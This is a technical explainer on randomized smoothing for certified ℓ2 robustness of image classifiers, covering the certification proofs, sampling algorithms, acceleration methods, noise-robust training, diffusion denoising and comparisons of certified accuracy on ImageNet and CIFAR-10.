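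Choosing f means dividing the input space into a region labelled A and a region labelled B. At a point z, the ratio of the noise density around x + δ to the density around x is

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta^{\top}z}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant}\Big)$$

The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. Consider two small patches of the input space that have the same probability around x, where f labels the patch farther along δ as A and the other as B. Swapping the labels leaves A's total probability around x unchanged but lowers it around x + δ, because the ratio is smaller on the patch that A gains.

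In the worst case, no such swap remains, so f must be a linear classifier that returns A up to some flat boundary perpendicular to δ and B beyond it. This argument is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.

Only the noise along δ now matters, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For A to win a share p_A around x, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Moving the input towards the boundary by r shortens this distance by r, so A's share becomes

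$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This is more than one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other f with the same p_A gives A at least as large a share, so the radius holds for all of them. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. After a shift of 0.4, A still has at least 68% of the votes, and after a shift of 0.64 it may have only half.

With more than two classes, the worst case has two parallel boundaries. One determines how far A's share can fall, and the other how far the runner-up's can rise. In the earlier example, A's share can fall from 0.8 to 0.41 and the runner-up's can rise from 0.1 to 0.41 at a distance of 0.53, which is the certified radius.

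### Why no larger ball is possible

The worst-case linear classifier is a possible base classifier because it produces the same vote shares that the defender observed. If it is the real f, a shift slightly longer than R toward its boundary changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. The boundary could face in any direction, so for every perturbation longer than R, there is a possible f for which the prediction changes. Therefore, p_A and p_B alone are not enough to certify a larger ball, or any larger region that contains the ball of radius R.

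A particular smoothed classifier may still be much more stable than its certificate shows. Suppose x is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A wins 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. But moving x in either direction leaves fewer noisy copies in B's interval, so A wins everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

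For a linear f with two classes, the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary. Although the formula contains σ as a factor, doubling σ lowers p_A by just enough to leave this radius unchanged. More noise therefore doesn't automatically give a larger radius, and a defender gains from it only if f still recognises the noisy images.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how much noise f can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues consider a classifier that first averages every 2 × 2 block of a picture. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the classifier can handle twice the σ and has twice the certified radius. However, the larger radius doesn't allow a larger uniform change to every pixel, because the same change per pixel produces a perturbation twice as long in a picture with four times as many pixels.

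### The same guarantee as a Lipschitz bound

Levine et al. (2019) and Salman et al. (2019) published a more general result. If h is any function with values between 0 and 1, and ĥ(x) is its average over Gaussian noise around x, then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

Let h be 1 where f returns a given class and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is the probability that f returns that class under the noise. Shifting the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. Class A therefore remains more probable than class B as long as r is less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the certified radius.

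The noise supplies the Lipschitz constant, however steep the network is, so no layer needs restricting.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share nearly doubles the certified radius. The raw share has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ, which would certify a radius of 0.61. The theorem gives 1.16, because a share close to 100% can fall only slowly at first as the input moves away from the original point.

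### Predicting a class

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a real network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their prediction algorithm, PREDICT, has three steps.

1. Draw n noise samples, add each one to x, and run f on every noisy copy.
2. Count the votes, and find the two classes with the most.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split the votes of these two classes so unevenly. If the two-sided p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise, abstain.

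With α = 0.001, the procedure returns a class at a split of 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. This guarantee covers only agreement with g, which can itself misclassify the image.

### Certifying a radius

The certification algorithm, CERTIFY, also needs a lower bound on p_A.

1. Draw a small number of noise samples, n₀, and take the most frequent class as a guess for A. Cohen's team used 100 samples.
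2. Draw n fresh samples, typically 100,000, and count how often f returns A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, below which a count this high would have a probability of at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh samples because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for a class chosen before the count. Suppose there are two classes and f returns each with probability one half. In 100 samples, each class gets 50 votes on average, but the class with more votes gets about 54. A bound based on the larger count would be too high up to twice as often as α allows, because either class could get enough votes by chance to cause the error.

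With fresh samples, the guessed class has no such advantage. A wrong guess in the first step also doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the lower bound for the wrong class will almost never exceed one half, and the algorithm abstains when it doesn't.

The last step uses 1 − p_A as the upper bound on p_B. This makes the certified radius smaller when the remaining votes are spread over many classes, but Cohen and colleagues observed that most of them usually go to one runner-up.

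The failure probability α applies to each image separately. With α = 0.001, an average of up to ten of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images could receive a false certificate. Cohen's team derived a correction that turns the measured certified accuracy into a proper lower bound. At 99.9% confidence, the correction subtracts about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 test images and about 1 point for 500.

### A worked example and its ceiling

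If σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and f returns the guessed class on 99,000 of the noisy copies, the lower bound on p_A is 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or 1.145. A defender who knew that p_A was exactly 0.99 could certify 1.163, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 2%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other vote counts.

| Votes for A out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
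|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.120 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.632 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.500 |
| 99,990 | 0.99976 | 1.745 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 |

When the vote count is near its maximum, a few more votes increase the radius substantially. The last 100 votes add 0.4 to the radius, nearly as much as an increase from 60,000 to 90,000 votes.

Even unanimous votes certify only 1.91. If f returned A for every possible input, the true radius would be infinite, but no finite sample can prove this. With n unanimous votes, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), because for any smaller p_A a unanimous result would have a probability below α. The largest radius the algorithm can certify is therefore

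$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

More samples raise this ceiling slowly. At α = 0.001, it is 1.50σ with 100 samples, 2.46σ with 1,000, 3.20σ with 10,000, 3.81σ with 100,000 and 4.35σ with a million. Cohen and colleagues say 4σ needs roughly 100,000 samples, but the formula gives about 218,000. Changing α also has little effect. Making it a hundred times smaller lowers the ceiling in the worked example from 1.91 to 1.84.

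Because of this ceiling, plots of certified accuracy against radius suddenly drop to zero. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0. A summary table in the same paper lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for a radius of 2.0, but the ceiling makes that impossible, and the detailed results show that the table's accuracy figure is for σ = 1.0. To certify much larger radii, a defender has to raise σ.

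### How an attacker can force an abstention

The certificate guarantees that the ideal classifier g gives the same answer everywhere within the radius, but PREDICT only estimates that answer from a sample of votes, so it may not return it.

In the worked example, class A starts with at least 98.9% of the votes, and the certified radius is 1.145. A shift of 1.10 lies inside the radius but could lower A's share to 54%. With 100 samples, PREDICT needs 67 votes when only two classes compete, so it would abstain more than 99% of the time. The attacker would have stopped the system from answering without making it give a wrong answer, which may be enough for someone attacking a content filter or a vehicle.

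Using more samples shrinks the zone in which this works. With 10,000 samples, a share of 54% is almost always enough for an answer.

A defender can also certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a large lead, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. In the worked example, A's share stays above 75% for shifts of up to 0.5 × (2.29 − 0.67), or about 0.81. Within that distance, PREDICT abstains at most about 3% of the time, even with 100 samples. For models that predict numbers instead of classes, *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) directly bounds what the finite-sample predictor returns within a radius.

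Abstentions are much rarer without an attack. The table shows how PREDICT performed on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Samples | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points, but 7 of those points become wrong answers and only 4 become correct ones. Using a small sample therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack.

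### What certification costs

In 2019, with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image using 100 samples, and CERTIFY took 110 seconds using 100,000. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days on one machine, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500.

Certification this slow is practical for a defender who tests a model once before release, but probably not for one who wants a certificate for every incoming picture. Several researchers have tried to make certification faster, and their methods differ in how much of the original guarantee they keep.

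### Stopping as soon as the votes are clear

The safest way to reduce the number of samples is to use better statistics. Voráček (2024) observes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that most images don't need 100,000 samples. If the true vote share is 0.5 and the defender only wants to know whether it exceeds 0.4, 1,000 samples reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about two in a billion.

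Voráček uses confidence sequences, which give a new interval after each sample and guarantee with probability 1 − α that all of the intervals are correct at once. A defender can therefore check the interval after every sample and stop once it looks good. Doing this with the Clopper–Pearson bound would break its guarantee, because each recomputed bound is another chance to be wrong.

One way to build such a sequence is to update the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on, and to divide the failure probability α among these updates. The k-th update gets α/(k(k + 1)), and these amounts add up to α.

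The other construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of p_A, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each successive vote at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α, so the defender rules out any value for which the gambler reaches 1/α.

For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1 requires showing that p_A exceeds 0.69. If every vote goes to A, the betting method can stop after 25 samples at α = 0.001. A defender who had fixed the sample size in advance would have needed 19. The betting method needs six more because it lets the defender stop at any time.

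On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was robust at a radius of 0.5, and about 2,100 at radii of 1.25 and 2. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries a few preset sample sizes in turn, needed between 1,976 and 4,623.

The method keeps the original guarantee for each image, with the same α. It is faster, but it only determines whether an image can be certified at one radius chosen in advance. Finding the largest certifiable radius still requires a precise estimate of p_A, and Voráček needed nearly 200,000 samples on average to narrow the interval to a width of 0.01. The method is also still slow for images whose vote share is close to the threshold.

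Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound. The standard bound is too cautious, especially for high vote shares, because vote counts can take only whole values. Adding a random number to the calculation makes the failure probability exactly α and yields a higher bound. The typical gain is small; with unanimous votes in the worked example, the median radius rises from 1.906 to 1.919. The defender must accept the first random number drawn, because redrawing to get a larger radius would void the guarantee.

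### Replacing the votes with a formula

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once on the clean image instead of on noisy copies. They compute how its internal features would change if those features responded linearly to noise, which gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores. A formula called the Laplace bridge then converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities that add up to 1.

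The method draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability. It then computes the radius from this count as CERTIFY does from its votes. Drawing from the Dirichlet distribution is much faster than running a network, so certification took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 seconds for ordinary sampling and 24.9 seconds for Voráček's betting method. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the method cut the time for one CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

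Lin and colleagues' proof doesn't support their claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound limits only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. It doesn't account for any mismatch between that distribution and the real votes, which drawing more samples can't correct. The paper does bound the distance between the Gaussian and the Dirichlet distribution when the spread of the scores is small, but this bound contains an unspecified constant and isn't used to compute the radius.

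The paper also does not bound the error of the linear approximation. It justifies the approximation only for small noise, but on a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 28.

Their results suggest that the mismatch can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 confirmed a majority vote for the correct class on only 8.4% of the images, while Laplace-bridged smoothing "certified" 85.4%. If both figures come from the same network and images, as the comparison implies, the method wrongly reports a majority for the correct class on about three quarters of the images. A defender could use the method for quick estimates after checking it against real votes, but shouldn't report its output as a certificate.

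### Guaranteeing an average instead of each image

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a weaker guarantee. Its proxy certificate can wrongly approve an input whose prediction an attacker has changed, but it limits these errors to an average of 5% of all future inputs, or another rate that the defender chooses.

The defender first runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. The defender then adds noise to each image once, records the network's confidence, and sets a threshold that few of the failed images exceed, since only those images can lead to false approvals. To judge a new input, the method adds noise once and checks whether the network's confidence is above the threshold.

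This takes one run of the network, plus 50 more to choose the class by majority vote, compared with 2,000 runs for the randomized smoothing it replaces. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each method certified with a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5, whether or not the predicted class was correct.

| Radius | Randomized smoothing, 2,000 runs | Proxy certificate, 51 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
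| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none |

The losses grow with the radius because the threshold must allow for an attacker who shifts the input. This allowance follows the same formula as the vote share in the proof above. To keep false approvals below 5% under attack, their rate on the calibration images must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.50 and 0.08% at 0.75.

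With 500 calibration images, the method can't establish a rate below 1/501, or 0.2%, which probably explains the missing result at a radius of 0.75. By the same formula, certifying at that radius would take about 1,200 images. A variant that samples heavily during calibration reaches 0.75 with a vision Transformer as the classifier. It certified up to 38.9% of the images, versus 59.8% for full randomized smoothing.

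At a radius of 0.14, the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, well below the 5% limit. But the limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, so their share of approved inputs can be higher. If the method approves 56% of inputs and false approvals reach 5% of all inputs, about one approval in eleven is false. The rate can also exceed 5% for particular classes, and the guarantee no longer holds if the clean images in use stop resembling the calibration images.

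Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing a large dataset or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. Running the full certificate on every input that the proxy rejects raises the share of pictures certified at a radius of 0.14 to 72.4%. But this takes 829 runs per picture on average, so it is only 2.4 times as fast as certifying every picture in full. The proxy's approvals also still carry only the average guarantee.

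## Training the base classifier to handle noise

The certificate holds for any base classifier, but its radius depends on how often that classifier classifies noisy copies of the input correctly. An ordinary network rarely classifies them correctly. Even at σ = 0.25, nearly every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies far from the original, at an ℓ2 distance between 13.3 and 14.4.

Smoothing requires the base classifier to classify noisy images, which are unlike its training data if it was trained only on clean images. This is why the CIFAR-10 network that Lin and colleagues smoothed without training it on noise did slightly worse than random guessing at σ = 0.5.

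### Gaussian augmentation

The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, keep its label and train as usual. This needs no extra gradient computations. Cohen and colleagues trained all their main networks this way, following Lécuyer's team.

Their justification starts from F_y(x), the probability that the network's output gives to the correct class y. The defender wants the average of F_y over the noise to be high, since this average is a smooth stand-in for the share of votes. By Jensen's inequality,

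$$-\log\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[F_y(x+\xi)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[-\log F_y(x+\xi)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy images, which Gaussian augmentation minimizes. Reducing this loss also limits the left-hand side, which is small when the average probability of the correct class is close to 1. But the two sides can be far apart. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another, the left-hand side is 0.80 and the right-hand side is 3.51.

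The noise level trades off accuracy against the size of the certificates. These are Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at five ℓ2 radii.

| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which rises with σ. But heavier noise also hides detail the network needs. Between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.00, clean accuracy falls by 23 points, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 falls by 11.

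At radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, the best of the three noise levels was half the radius, so half the radius is a reasonable first setting for a defender who knows which radius matters. On CIFAR-10 the best noise level was sometimes higher. At a radius of 1.5, for example, σ = 1.0 certified 14% of the images and σ = 0.5 certified only 8%.

The training noise should match the noise used for voting. When Cohen and colleagues held the voting noise at σ = 0.5 and varied the training noise, any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much. A defender who wants to change σ later has to train another network.

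### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Gaussian augmentation teaches the network to recognise noisy copies of the training images. The certificate, however, is about what happens when an attacker moves the image before the noise arrives. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore trained on noisy copies of adversarial examples. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier:

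$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\Big(-\log\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[F_y(x'+\xi)\big]\Big)$$

This attack lowers the averaged probability of the correct class, the left-hand side of Jensen's inequality. Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried an attack that raises the average loss, the right-hand side, and found it ineffective.

The order of the logarithm and the average can change which point an attack finds. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies of an image, and the attacker can move the image to one of two points. At the first point, the correct class gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on the two copies, and at the second it gets 0.4 on both. An attack on the average loss moves the image to the first point, where that loss is 3.51 instead of 0.92, even though one of the two votes there is still correct. SmoothAdv moves it to the second point, where both votes are wrong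 and the averaged probability of the correct class is 0.40 instead of 0.45.

Salman and colleagues estimate the expectation by averaging over m noise samples. Writing ℓ_i for the loss on the i-th noisy copy, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{x'}\Big(-\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_y(x'+\xi_i)\Big)=\frac{\sum_i F_y(x'+\xi_i)\,\nabla_{x'}\ell_i}{\sum_i F_y(x'+\xi_i)}$$

This is an average of the loss gradients on the copies, with each copy weighted in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the correct class on that copy. At the first point in the example, the copy with probability 0.9 gets 99.9% of the weight. The attack therefore mostly follows the gradients from copies that the network still classifies correctly. With a single noise sample, the only weight is 1, so the two attacks use the same gradient.

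Training on one image then takes three steps.

1. Draw m noise samples. Salman and colleagues used between one and eight.
2. Run PGD under an ℓ2 budget, with the gradient estimate above and the same noise samples at every step.
3. Add those noise samples to the finished adversarial example, and update the network on the m noisy images.

With eight noise samples and a two-step attack, for example, this takes 16 gradient computations for the attack and eight for the update, while Gaussian augmentation needs one. Salman and colleagues also tried an estimator that uses only the network's outputs. Unlike the one above, it is unbiased, but it produced weak attacks, probably because its estimates vary too much from sample to sample.

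The training attack is only a heuristic, but it can't invalidate the guarantee because the trained network goes through the same certification algorithm as any other base classifier. A weak attack may lead to smaller certificates but not to false ones.

SmoothAdv, using the same ResNet-50 as Cohen and colleagues, raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at 3.0. Clean accuracy fell from 67% to 65% at the smaller radius and from 44% to 40% at the larger. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 22% to 38%. Pre-training on other images added seven percentage points at a radius of 0.25 but nothing at 1.0.

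Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier was noticeably less effective. It makes the network stable close to clean images, but the votes are the network's predictions on noisy copies, which lie much farther away.

### Consistency regularization

A cheaper option is to penalize disagreement among the noisy copies directly, without generating attacks. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), Jeong and Shin add this term to the ordinary training loss:

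$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\xi)\big)\big]+\eta\,H\big(\hat F(x)\big)$$

Here F̂(x) is the network's average prediction over the noisy copies. The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each copy's prediction is from that average. The second part is the entropy of the average, which is low when the prediction is confident. Without the entropy term, a network could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every class the same probability on every copy. The constants λ and η set the strength of each part.

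On CIFAR-10 the method roughly matches SmoothAdv, with a certified accuracy of 58.1% compared with 57.6% at a radius of 0.5. On ImageNet it trails SmoothAdv by six points at a radius of 0.5 and by three points at 3.0, where it still beats plain Gaussian augmentation by five points. Jeong and Shin report that training stays stable over a wide range of settings.

### Denoising with a pretrained diffusion model

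All three methods require training a network for the chosen noise level. Denoised smoothing avoids this by removing noise from each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, and the theorem allows any base classifier, so the certificate holds without a new proof.

A 2020 paper by Salman and others introduced the idea with denoisers trained for the purpose, but its method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the purpose-trained denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such a model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so it is already trained to denoise.

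The defender only has to find the step of the diffusion process that matches σ. At step t, a diffusion model expects a scaled image plus noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The constant α_t falls as t increases, so later steps contain more noise. Randomized smoothing produces x + σξ. Multiplying this by √α_t gives the image the right scale, and the noise is right as well if

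$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

The diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues used take colour values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale is therefore 1.0 on the model's scale, which requires α_t = 0.5. The defender finds the diffusion step with that value, multiplies the noisy image by √0.5, or 0.71, and passes it to the denoiser.

An image generator would then repeat the denoising step hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues run it only once and use the model's immediate estimate of the clean image. They found that classifiers were more accurate on these estimates than on the output of the full process, even though the full process produces sharper pictures when generating from scratch. They argue that the first step already has all the available information about the original, while later steps add new noise and fill in details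 that may be wrong. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also warns that errors accumulate over many steps, until the result differs substantially from the clean image.

On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Carlini and colleagues achieved this without training either of the two models it uses. The same models also work at other noise levels, because the defender can choose another diffusion step.

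The improvement comes from larger models and extra training data as well as denoising. The classifier has 305 million parameters and the diffusion model 552 million, compared with about 25 million for a ResNet-50. An equally large classifier trained directly on noisy images would probably achieve part of the same gain.

At a radius of 3.0, the method certified only 13.1%. Yang and colleagues had reached 23.4% in 2021 with an ensemble of networks trained together to resist attacks. The number of samples may explain part of this gap. Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 per ImageNet image. With σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows at most three votes for other classes out of 10,000 samples, but about 100 out of 100,000.

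The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%, higher than any earlier method. At a radius of 1.0, the fine-tuned classifier reached 35.5%, below the 39.6% of SmoothAdv with extra data. Denoising also slows certification. At the reported speed of 825 images per second, 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image take about two minutes, whereas the smaller network of Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on an older graphics card.

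A defender can combine denoising with a network already trained on noise. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) first clean the image with a diffusion model and then smooth the prediction locally around the result. They report that this raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. The ensemble by Yang and colleagues had already reached 39.8% at that radius, so the improvement over earlier work is about 13 points rather than 17.

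### Choosing a noise level for each image

The standard theorem holds only if σ is the same for every image. Choosing σ separately for each image seems better, because some images stay recognisable under much more noise than others, but the theorem would then no longer apply.

The proof compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. Suppose a rule assigns σ = 0.25 to an image, and class A wins 99% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.58. An attacker then shifts the image by 0.1, to a point where the rule assigns σ = 1.0 and class B wins. The attack succeeds well inside the radius because the certificate applies to a classifier that uses σ = 0.25 everywhere.

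In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate still holds where σ stays constant. If the rule provably chooses the same σ within a distance R_σ of the image, and ordinary certification at that σ gives a radius R_c, then the prediction can't change within the smaller of the two distances. Within that distance, the classifier behaves exactly like one with a fixed σ.

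A second use of randomized smoothing certifies the choice of σ. A small network, the variance estimator, takes noisy copies of the image and votes for one of a few allowed noise levels. The noise in these copies is fixed at a level no lower than the highest allowed one, so that the estimator's certificates aren't needlessly small. The classifier then votes on copies with the chosen amount of noise. Each certification may fail with probability at most α/2, so the chance that either fails is at most α.

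Suppose the estimator in the example above uses noise of 1.0. If at least 95% of its votes go to σ = 0.25, that choice is certified up to a radius of 1.64, and the final radius remains 0.58. If the lower bound on that share is only 60%, the choice is certified up to 0.25, which becomes the final radius.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues measured the certified radius of each training image at every allowed noise level, using only 100 noisy copies each. Levels that gave larger radii received more weight in the training labels. They also added Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty, because an estimator that switches between levels limits the final certificate.

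On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At a radius of 2.0, Multiscale was 8.2 points better.

A fixed noise level can also outperform the dual method. In the same experiment, ordinary diffusion denoising with σ = 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the three smaller radii, whereas the dual method certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%, even though only the dual method used a fine-tuned classifier. A defender who cares about one particular radius should therefore keep σ fixed.

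Varying the noise is more useful when one model must certify both small and large radii. On CIFAR-10, the dual method's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 45.3%, compared with 32.2% for a fixed σ of 1.0. At a radius of 2.0, which is too large to certify with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, its certified accuracy was 6.7%. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

### Networks that need no noise

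Lipschitz networks need no noise or sampling, and their certificates hold with certainty. Until recently, however, they were small and performed poorly on ImageNet.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. Its network multiplies features by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect them without changing distances. It then moves some features to neighbouring positions to spread information across the image, and takes the absolute value of some of the features. Earlier methods used considerable computation to rebuild each orthogonal matrix from other parameters, whereas LipNeXt updates the matrices directly and corrects small rounding errors once per pass through the data.

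At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. This is about eight points more than an earlier Lipschitz network, but well below the 37% certified and 57% clean accuracy that Cohen and colleagues achieved in 2019 with a network about 80 times smaller. A second LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, reached a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The 2019 network certified 49% at a radius of 0.5, so its certified accuracy at 0.14 is at least 49%.

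The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. With additional synthetic training images, LipNeXt reached 55.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42, while fine-tuned diffusion denoising reached 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. At a radius of 0.14, LipNeXt reached 81.7%, which may be close to what denoising would achieve at that radius.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable in security-critical applications, and that reducing it takes far more samples. The second claim is overstated, because by the formula for the sampling ceiling, cutting the chance from 0.1% to 0.001% takes only two-thirds more samples to keep the same maximum radius.

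The stronger argument for Lipschitz networks is speed, since they certify an image in one run. They also always return an answer, so an attacker can't force them to abstain. For a system that must certify every input as it arrives, these advantages may outweigh their lower accuracy.

### Certified accuracies at equal radii

The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at five ℓ2 radii, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets where known. Most rows use the best noise level for each radius, so the figures in one row can come from different models. Dual smoothing uses the same model at every radius, which puts it at a disadvantage.

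| Method | Date | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| SmoothAdv | 2019 | 56% (65%) | – | 37% (54%) | 27% (40%) | 20% (40%) |
| Consistency regularization | 2020 | 50% (55%) | 44% (55%) | 34% (55%) | 24% (41%) | 17% (41%) |
| Ensemble by Yang and colleagues | 2021 | 46.8% (52.2%) | 44.4% (55.2%) | 39.8% (49.8%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 23.4% (49.8%) |
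| Diffusion denoising | June 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| DiffSmooth | August 2023 | – | – | 53.0% | – | – |
| Dual smoothing | December 2025 | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) | 33.6% (74.0%) | 17.0% (74.0%) | – |
| LipNeXt | January 2026 | – | 22.4% (41.0%) | – | – | – |

Differences of two or three percentage points mean little here because the test samples are small. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, which gives a sampling error of about two points, and Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000.

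Diffusion denoising clearly leads at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 and preserves the most clean accuracy. It is the natural first choice for a defender who needs certificates of that size and has a diffusion model trained on similar images. Without such a model, or for larger radii, the defender should start with Gaussian augmentation, add the consistency penalty, and try SmoothAdv if there is enough computing power.

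The table leaves out the higher figures that Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, because they don't come from real votes.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) evaluated a publicly released CIFAR-10 network with ordinary randomized smoothing at σ = 0.25. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 39.2% of the standard test images but only 24.0% of CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images. The certificates are equally valid on the new images, but the network classifies fewer of them correctly by a large enough majority. The 15-point drop is as large as the gain from replacing Gaussian augmentation with SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

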